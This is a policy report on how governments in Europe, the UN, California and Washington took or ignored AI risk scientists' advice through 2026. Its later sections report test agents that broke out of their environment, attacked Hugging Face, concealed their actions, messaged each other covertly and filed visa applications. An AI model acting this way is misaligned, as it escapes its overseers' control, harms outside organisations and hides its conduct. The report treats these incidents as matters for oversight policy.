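After Paris, the scientists started publishing more often. In October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued an update on what models could do, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and in November Bengio and colleagues issued one on technical safeguards. According to both updates, the advisory panel was made up of 30 countries, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD. The updates' writers included researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

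The second full edition appeared in early February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Over 100 independent experts wrote it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and the British government still sponsored it. The report kept "safety" in its title, and the renamed UK institute still ran its secretariat.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists 29 countries that nominated panel members, the same countries as in 2025 minus the United States. The press release's total of "over 30 countries and international organisations" exceeds 30 only because it includes the organisations. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He said that the greater the consensus around the world, the better.

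The scientists lost fairly little in practice. The report doesn't need American approval, and researchers at American universities could still write for it. The scientists did lose a nominee who could take its findings into the US government, which oversees most of the leading developers. Some findings may still have reached the government, since American officials read drafts.

The administration did not say why it withdrew. It may have objected to the content, or it may have been leaving international efforts in general, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration later the same month, which slightly weakens the second explanation. Both the declaration and Bengio's report are non-binding, and the obvious difference between them is that the report is about risk.

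### New Delhi

The India AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, drew delegates from over 100 countries, more than 20 heads of state, and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind. IAPS, a think tank that works on AI risk, reported in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the Indian government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weaker on commitments. TIME reported that the summit was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, and said the same of the Paris summit.

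It is unclear how much attention the New Delhi summit's official programme gave to Bengio's report. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) does not mention the report and is even further from the scientists' concerns than the Paris declaration.

| | Paris declaration, 2025 | New Delhi declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries endorsing | 58 | 87 |
| United States and UK | Neither | Both |
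| China | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions Bengio's report | No | No |
| Mentions safety | Yes, and praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits | No |
| What it calls a risk | False or manipulated content | Nothing |

The New Delhi text comes closest to mentioning severe risk where it states that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects". It also recognises a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons, for which the proposed name had been the AI Safety Commons. The consultancy DGA Group's report *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists the name change and the omission of "inclusivity" among the signs of compromise.

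As in Paris, the drafters had finished before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft sent to member states on 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word and already uses the new name for the Commons. The second edition of the risk report had come out about a week earlier, so the drafters would have had little time to use it.

Both changes brought the text closer to US preferences, as did its references to national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures". Kratsios, who led the US delegation, rejected global governance of AI outright. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concluded that the US may support cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding. This doesn't prove that India removed "safety" to win US support, because the reported US objections to the Paris text were about other words, and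 the Indian government had its own reasons for wanting a summit about development.

Britain's signature is harder to explain. The Labour government, in power for both summits, said it refused to sign in Paris because the text was unclear on global governance and weak on national security. It then endorsed a declaration that is vaguer about governance and has only one short paragraph on security. Either British priorities had changed within a year, or the reason given in 2025 was incomplete. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits, so a wish not to stand apart from Washington is a plausible missing reason, though nobody in the government has said so.

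The companies also committed to less in New Delhi than they had in Seoul. In Seoul they had promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In New Delhi they agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages. IAPS calls this a retreat but adds that the Seoul promises had achieved little, since several companies had yet to publish the frameworks they had promised. At the same summit, Altman suggested to the leaders that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away and called for an international body for AI like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The leaders' declaration still left out the risks that the scientists study.

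### Geneva in 2027

The president of Switzerland announced in New Delhi that his country would host the next summit, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, Swissinfo reported. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from the Swiss communications office, gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and to promote its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

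The word "safe" has returned, in second place. Here it refers to how people use AI, which may or may not include the possibility that a system acts against its users. The Swiss government says it has kept the plan open to new developments.

It also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a particle physicist, to help shape the summit. She ran CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She has experience of getting governments to fund research and listen to it, though she is not an AI risk scientist. Before the summit, the Swiss will hold consultations open to researchers. Going by Paris and New Delhi, these will matter more to risk scientists than a place at the summit, because officials will still be able to change the text.

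## Which other governments and bodies still asked scientists for advice?

Three other channels stayed open or opened to outside AI risk scientists after January 2025. The European Commission had independent experts write its code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI and appointed its members despite American opposition. California's governor asked academics how to regulate frontier models, then signed a law that adopted some of their recommendations. The European and Californian work had begun in 2024, so neither was a reaction to the change of government in Washington.

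### The experts who wrote the European code

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, but mostly in broad terms. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice spells out how to meet them. Until European standards are ready, in August 2027 or later, companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

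The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, divided the drafting among four groups. *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Werner, 2024) lists their subjects as transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and companies' internal risk management. According to the European Commission, the office picked the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation while also running the International AI Safety Report.

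According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 experts wrote the final text of the code, dated 10 July 2025. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, academics, AI safety experts and copyright holders. The chairs had published three drafts by March 2025, and participants could comment at meetings or in writing. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the code was adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

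The outsiders in Brussels had a stronger position than advisers, because they wrote the text and officials decided whether to accept it. Members of the British taskforce's board advised officials, who then wrote the policy.

The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI nor the Paris declaration included loss of control. One of the scientists most worried about it helped write the chapter, and the requirement to assess it is the closest thing in the code to a provision that someone could trace to risk scientists.

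But legislators had passed the AI Act before the Commission appointed any chairs, and its preamble already mentions problems of control and of alignment with human intent. The experts turned that mention into something companies have to assess, which is a smaller achievement than persuading a government to consider the danger in the first place.

The drafters also narrowed the chapter. An earlier draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft only listed it as a risk for companies to consider. Bias researchers therefore lost influence in Brussels about a month after Kyle had removed their subject from the British institute's work.

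IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that industry groups called the finished code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to companies. With so many participants, it is hard to tell whose comments led to which changes. Most of the large American developers signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

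The AI Act also gives scientists a standing role through a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the Commission a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", about a model that may pose a systemic risk, even if the model falls below the Act's numerical thresholds. Unusually, the panel can do this without waiting for officials to ask. The Commission then decides whether to investigate. No alert is known to have led the Commission to act, so for now the panel is an example of scientists having access to government rather than influence over it.

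### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, in August 2025. It adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*. The United States let the resolution pass, although it was willing to vote against other texts that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

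They had changed their minds by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a large state-owned bank.

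According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She objected to the UN's role, much as Kratsios did in New Delhi the same month. Nothing in the UN's account suggests that she disputed the risks of AI or criticised AI risk scientists.

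The panel's members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Landes reported in *Despite Explosive US Opposition, UN Gives Green Light to AI Panel* that one of those chosen was Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel must cover AI's opportunities and social effects as well as its risks, so researchers who specialise in severe risk presumably hold a minority of the seats.

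Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less technology, as a "core issue". Britain asked members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Britain's request is more useful to risk scientists because members are likely to disagree about loss of control, and a panel with no agreed way of recording disagreement may leave out whatever its members dispute.

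The UN panel's annual report will review existing research, as Bengio's report does, so the two may compete for the same readers. The UN version has a mandate from far more countries, including many that had no say at Bletchley. But the United States voted against the UN panel's members and declined to back the latest edition of Bengio's report. No government decision that traces to the UN panel has been found, but its members only took their seats in February 2026.

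### California asks for a report

The process in California began in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophes and hire outside auditors. The risk scientists Bengio and Hinton had publicly supported the bill. Newsom's office announced alongside the veto that Fei-Fei Li (whom it called the "godmother of AI"), the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, would help the state work out what to do instead (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024).

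Li had opposed SB 1047, so the governor had picked at least one lead adviser who already agreed with him about the bill. She kept her role in California after losing her seat on the Homeland Security board.

The three published their findings in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any bill. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check. It cites the tobacco industry, which hid its own research on smoking, as a warning about what happens when only companies know the dangers of their products. Bengio and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan were among the 24 people who reviewed the draft.

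Bommasani and colleagues argue in the report that evidence should include modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as harms that have already happened. This is one of the report's less noticed principles, but probably the one that matters most to people who worry about loss of control. A forecast can meet California's standard more easily than the one Lutnick set two weeks earlier, when he told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks".

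### From the report to the statute

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) states that the law "builds on recommendations" in the report. Newsom had an obvious reason to claim that the report was useful, because he commissioned it. Following a single recommendation through the documents is a better check.

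Incident reporting is the easiest example to follow. Aviation, vaccine and cybersecurity regulators already collect reports of things that go wrong. Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring AI developers to report harmful events and letting users report them voluntarily. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes that passage and says that recent amendments "incorporate this recommendation".

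The result is section 22757.13 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

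This is the best evidence of influence in any of the three channels, because legislative staff identified both the advice and the clause that came from it. But the vetoed SB 1047 would also have required developers to report incidents, so the experts can claim more credit for the provision on reporting by the public than for the one on reporting by companies.

Bommasani and colleagues say the idea built on an earlier recommendation from NAIAC, the federal AI advisory committee, and that some of them had written that recommendation. The federal proposal therefore helped shape a state law.

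SB 53 also explicitly covers the scientists' main fear. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if this contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The committee's analysis relies heavily on Bengio's International AI Safety Report to explain the danger, and quotes its account of the "evidence dilemma", that acting early may prove unnecessary but waiting for proof may leave no time to act. Lawmakers in Sacramento therefore used the report for roughly the purpose that the drafters in Paris and New Delhi had ignored.

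### What companies supported and what they avoided

Anthropic supported SB 53, alongside labour, civil society and AI safety groups. The bill's formal sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill or wanted more changes. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* described the bill as shaped to suit the industry.

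Anthropic's support for the law makes it harder to tell how much the scientists influenced it. According to the law's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a company that did this well had little to lose from a law requiring its competitors to do the same. Lawmakers might have passed the same disclosure rules without an expert report, as long as one large developer wanted them.

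Advice that would have cost companies more is a better test of scientists' influence. Bommasani and colleagues call third-party risk assessment "essential" because outside evaluators are more numerous and more varied than a company's own staff and have no commercial ties to it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final law requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require an independent audit.

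The report also discusses a safe harbour that would legally protect independent researchers who test AI models. Companies' terms of service often forbid such testing, and over 350 researchers and advocates asked for protection in an open letter in March 2024. SB 53 does not include a safe harbour, which would have helped outside scientists more than almost anything else in the report.

The experts' advice mostly survived where it asked companies to disclose what they already knew, and failed where it would have let outsiders check.

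Scientists will not see much of the new incident reports either. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary with the companies' names removed. SB 53 does reserve seats for academics and AI experts in a consortium that would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but only if the state funds it.

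### The audit laws of 2026

California returned to audits on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

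Neither law requires companies to commission an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit may reduce a company's liability if its AI causes harm, which gives developers some reason to pay for one. AB 1405 has fairly strict independence rules that, for example, bar auditors from assessing their own earlier work or having a financial interest likely to affect their judgement. A university group that tests models could presumably register, which would give it a recognised role but no right to see a model.

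Both laws fit the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, must have known their report well, because she chaired the committee that had analysed SB 53. But CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes both her and Newsom on the reasons for the new laws, and neither mentions the report. OpenAI also supported the laws, so the scientists' role in them is even less certain than in SB 53.

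On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also convened an expert group to recommend how to strengthen California's AI safety laws. His order raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and of a government-verified "kill switch", an idea the British government had rejected. No list of the group's members has been found, so it is not yet clear whether they include risk scientists.

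New York and Illinois were considering frontier AI bills when the California report came out in June 2025, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the bills included annual third-party audits. Newsom later described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. No provision of the RAISE Act or of Illinois's SB 315 has been traced to a scientist's advice.

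### How far these bodies can bind developers

| Body or law | What it can require of frontier developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | Assess and reduce severe risks; the code is one way to comply | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| EU scientific panel | Nothing; it can alert the Commission | None |
| UN scientific panel | Nothing; it publishes an annual report | None |
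| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty to have an audit | None for going without one |

The UN panel has by far the widest political backing of these bodies, but it has no power over companies. SB 53, the scientists' best-documented success, is binding, but its penalties are small. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and for the smallest of these a maximum fine would be about 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Only California's attorney general can bring a case under the law, and Congress could override it with federal legislation.

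The European Commission has the strongest powers. Besides fining a developer, it can demand that the developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and an alert from the scientific panel could start that process. But a developer that withdrew a model from Europe could still use it internally in California, where SB 53 would require it to send the state a summary of the risks, normally every three months.

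## Who was heard in Washington after the AI incidents of 2026?

Severe AI risk returned to the agenda in Washington only after a series of incidents in 2026, in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' computers. Senators then arranged to hear from a few outside AI risk scientists. The White House dealt mainly with company heads, and by early December its main safety policy was an agreement that those companies could break without penalty.

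### Why the subject came back

The administration's attitude began to change before the best-known incident. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Business leaders influenced that decision more than the government's own testers did. The same month Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before public release. He seemed to be reacting to the models' skill at cyberattacks, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

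Seventeen months earlier, Trump had revoked the order that made developers report their safety tests. Now he wanted officials to see the models, but he let companies decide whether to offer them. The scheme did little for outside scientists, because officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments while they put the new order into effect.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Investigators found that nearly 700 agents had taken part and tried to hide what they had done, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. People had set the agents a goal for the test but had not told them to attack anyone.

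### Three outside speakers

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They were to have an hour. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme.

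Outside AI risk scientists were the only scheduled speakers in 2026, after being a small minority at Schumer's 2023 forum on catastrophic risk.

But Sanders, the host, sat with the Senate minority and could not bring a bill to the floor, as Schumer could when he held his forums as majority leader.

The briefing was private, so it left no public transcript like those of the 2023 hearings. It is also unclear how many senators came, which matters because very few had turned up to hear Bengio and Russell at the 2023 forum.

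On the morning of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to legislate before the November midterm elections, though a few senators were still trying.

One of them was Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Roll Call reported that the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

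Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected that Warner's bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. But he said he shared the concerns about AI safety, and he was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, called the same day for mandatory testing of models before release.

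The bill, the most obvious possible sign of the scientists' influence, came only 13 days after the briefing, so Warner had probably started on it earlier. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who spoke in support of it, pointed to the safety incidents that companies had disclosed in recent weeks. Those incidents are enough to explain the bill without Hinton's visit.

### What the investigators knew

Cotra gained access to the Senate in a new way, by working out what had happened in a particular break-in. A senator who wanted to know about it had few other people to ask, apart from the company whose agents were responsible. The scientists who testified in 2023 had mostly asked politicians to trust their forecasts about systems that did not exist yet, and a senator could reasonably prefer another expert's forecast.

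Officials had little ability to learn about the breakouts on their own. Companies disclosed some of them only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters summary. Others came out weeks or months late. Stan wrote that in the week Sanders announced his briefing, six research groups said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites to pass messages to one another. In October the White House was still considering whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches.

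An outside researcher can presumably find messages on other people's websites without OpenAI's permission. It is harder to work out what the agents were trying to do, because the company that ran the test owns the records. In an investigation published in August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. Investigators are unlikely to produce figures like these without the company's help.

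This kind of access also depends on officials staying uninformed. If companies had to report incidents promptly to a competent public body, senators would need someone like Cotra less. That would be a better system, and most risk scientists would presumably welcome it, even though it would make some of them less useful.

Investigating AI incidents can also be legally risky. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over the escaped agents. METR grew out of ARC Evals, which the British taskforce had recruited as a partner in 2023. The FTC may only want METR's evidence. Still, a small non-profit can afford lawyers much less easily than OpenAI can, and other researchers may hesitate to investigate the next incident.

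### Lunch at the White House

Company chiefs had easy access to governments. On 23 September, a week after the Senate briefing, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. Six days later Trump had lunch with the industry's leaders.

Trump had given his view of the risks in mid-September, in a phone call that Jensen Huang of Nvidia put on speaker at a technology conference in Los Angeles. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," Trump said. "The whole thing is a hoax." He also said that people had to be careful, but that this was no reason to stop an industry.

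The guests on 29 September included Huang, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, several Cabinet members and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Roll Call named no outside AI risk scientists among the guests. When a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, Stan reported.

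The signatories agreed to four layers of protection. Each company monitors its own models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for any attempt to hack or gain unintended access to other systems. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An external auditor checks the company, and an independent committee of its board reviews whether it has kept to the accord.

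The accord's part about unintended access is a response to loss of control, at least in the form it took that summer. The president had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, but about two weeks later he signed a document about models that act in ways their developers did not intend. The concession was narrow, because the accord treats this as a fault that each company can find and repair. Many risk scientists doubt that companies know how to do so for much more capable systems.

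The accord had no penalties and, at first, no timetable, but it said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

### Who sits on the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. It reports to him and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Stan noted that it had no budget or legal authority.

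Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Its vice chairs are Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance, the defence secretary and the treasury secretary are members. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, named two participants from outside government: David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's first AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

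These lists include no outside AI risk scientists. The two outside places went to an investor and a diplomat. Kupor had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm of Marc Andreessen, who sits on PCAST.

The force could still consult scientists without giving them a seat. Trump said it would deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. He did not mention scientists, but a research non-profit such as the Center for AI Safety could count as a public interest group. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, quoted an announcement that listed frontier developers first among those the force would engage. We found no report that the force has consulted an outside AI risk scientist, but this is fairly weak evidence that it has not, since officials can take advice without announcing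 it.

Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the US AI task force led by Jay Clayton would leave risk management mainly to industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called AI leaders' warnings of existential danger alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. He thought the people at the labs had to take responsibility. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton might let companies set up a self-regulatory industry body to write safety and security standards.

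Kupor sounded somewhat tougher. In an interview quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said the government would not simply rely on companies' own reports that they had done what they should. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check compliance and enforce the law. He opposed a broad slowdown in AI development because, he said, America's adversaries would carry on.

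According to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*, his plan was for the task force to focus less on assessing what frontier models can do than on setting standards for developers under existing criminal and civil law. Legal experts warned that the laws on product liability and hacking were not written with AI models in mind. To show that a developer was careless, a prosecutor also needs to know what the model could do, so the government would still need people who can assess capabilities.

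The force first acted in response to another incident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The force's four leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Michael took charge of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

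Reporting was an understandable first step because officials had repeatedly learned of incidents late, and a government can want to know about a hack without accepting anything Hinton or Bengio says about the future.

### A risk report from the science council

The force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has 120 days from that date to report to Trump, so the report is due in mid-February 2027 unless he extends the deadline. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) reported that the force must cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of regulating too much.

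At the same meeting, the force commissioned PCAST to write a separate report on AI risk. The council will examine three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

The third area, "model control", could matter a great deal to risk scientists. Lutnick did not mention loss of control among his examples when he listed CAISI's tasks in June 2025. Sixteen months later, the White House asked its science council about something that at least sounds similar. "Model control" might turn out to mean only who is responsible when a model does damage, but the escaped agents make it hard to leave out the broader question of loss of control.

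PCAST is an odd choice for the job, because nearly all its members are technology executives or investors. They include Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, so three of the six companies that signed the accord have a chief or founder on the council that will assess the risks of their products. Sacks co-chairs the council and takes part in the force that commissioned the report.

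PCAST's members know how companies build AI, and some have access to information that a university professor would struggle to get. But the council will need help with biosecurity and model control if it wants to say anything detailed about either. Submitting evidence to PCAST is probably the best opening the White House has created for outside scientists since January 2025. It is unclear whether the council wants their evidence, and we found no sign that it has asked for any.

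### Deadlines for the companies

The force met again on 12 November and discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal trouble. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report incidents. There was still no announcement of a legal duty to do so.

On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of January they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance. An earlier AP report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), noted that the administration had not said how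 it would monitor the accord.

The auditors may give outside scientists some work. Few organisations know how to check whether a model tries to escape from a test, and several of those that do are research non-profits. But the companies choose and pay the auditor. A scientist who takes the job will have access to a company's board, which is useful for safety, but may not have access to anyone in government.

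CAISSI could be the government's own check on the auditors, but it was still short of money and had no permanent head. OpenAI wanted a stronger public tester than the administration was funding, and had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. From January 2027 they will control committees, hearings and subpoenas, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. This could restore much of the access scientists had in 2023, because committee chairs largely decide who testifies. But the first hearings may favour company executives, since Democrats want them to explain the incidents.

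Some Democrats acted before January. Democratic leaders on House committees asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about any safety incident within 48 hours of detecting it. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that calls for enforceable standards developed by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

It is less clear that voters were asking for this. Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has drafted a bill to make developers liable for harm their systems cause, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails on AI. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But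 the pollsters asked about AI and data centres together, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. People who object to a data centre often worry about electricity bills and water, so we can infer fairly little from the result about how many voters fear loss of control.

The elections did not change Trump's position. At a summit in China later that month he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and said the United States opposed any rules that would stifle it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He can veto bills until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

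In November, Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had warned that people might lose control of far more capable systems. She asked how many more warnings from leading scientists and engineers lawmakers would need. Outside scientists had asked for a pause three and a half years earlier, but the warning Ansari passed on came from an executive.

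### Whose proposals became policy?

Outside AI risk scientists have no single programme, but some have publicly backed particular measures. Bengio and Hinton supported the Californian bill that would have required outside audits. Bengio and Russell signed the 2023 pause letter. The News International reported in an autumn 2026 headline that Hinton and Bengio had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global AI oversight body.

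| Measure | Who has wanted it | Federal policy in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Bengio and Hinton, as a legal duty; Cantwell, as a legal duty | Voluntary, for six companies |
| Government testing before release | Warner and Hawley, as a legal duty | Voluntary |
| Prompt incident reports | Warner and Cantwell, as a legal duty | National standards in preparation; no legal duty announced |
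| A pause in development | Bengio and Russell in 2023; Ansari in 2026 | Rejected |
| A global oversight body | Bengio and Hinton; Altman has proposed something similar | Opposed by Trump |

Policy came to cover more of the subjects that concerned the scientists. By December 2026 the administration had a pre-release testing scheme, an agreement on audits and an official inquiry into model control, none of which it had in early 2025. But whenever the scientists wanted a measure to be mandatory, the administration chose a voluntary version or did nothing.

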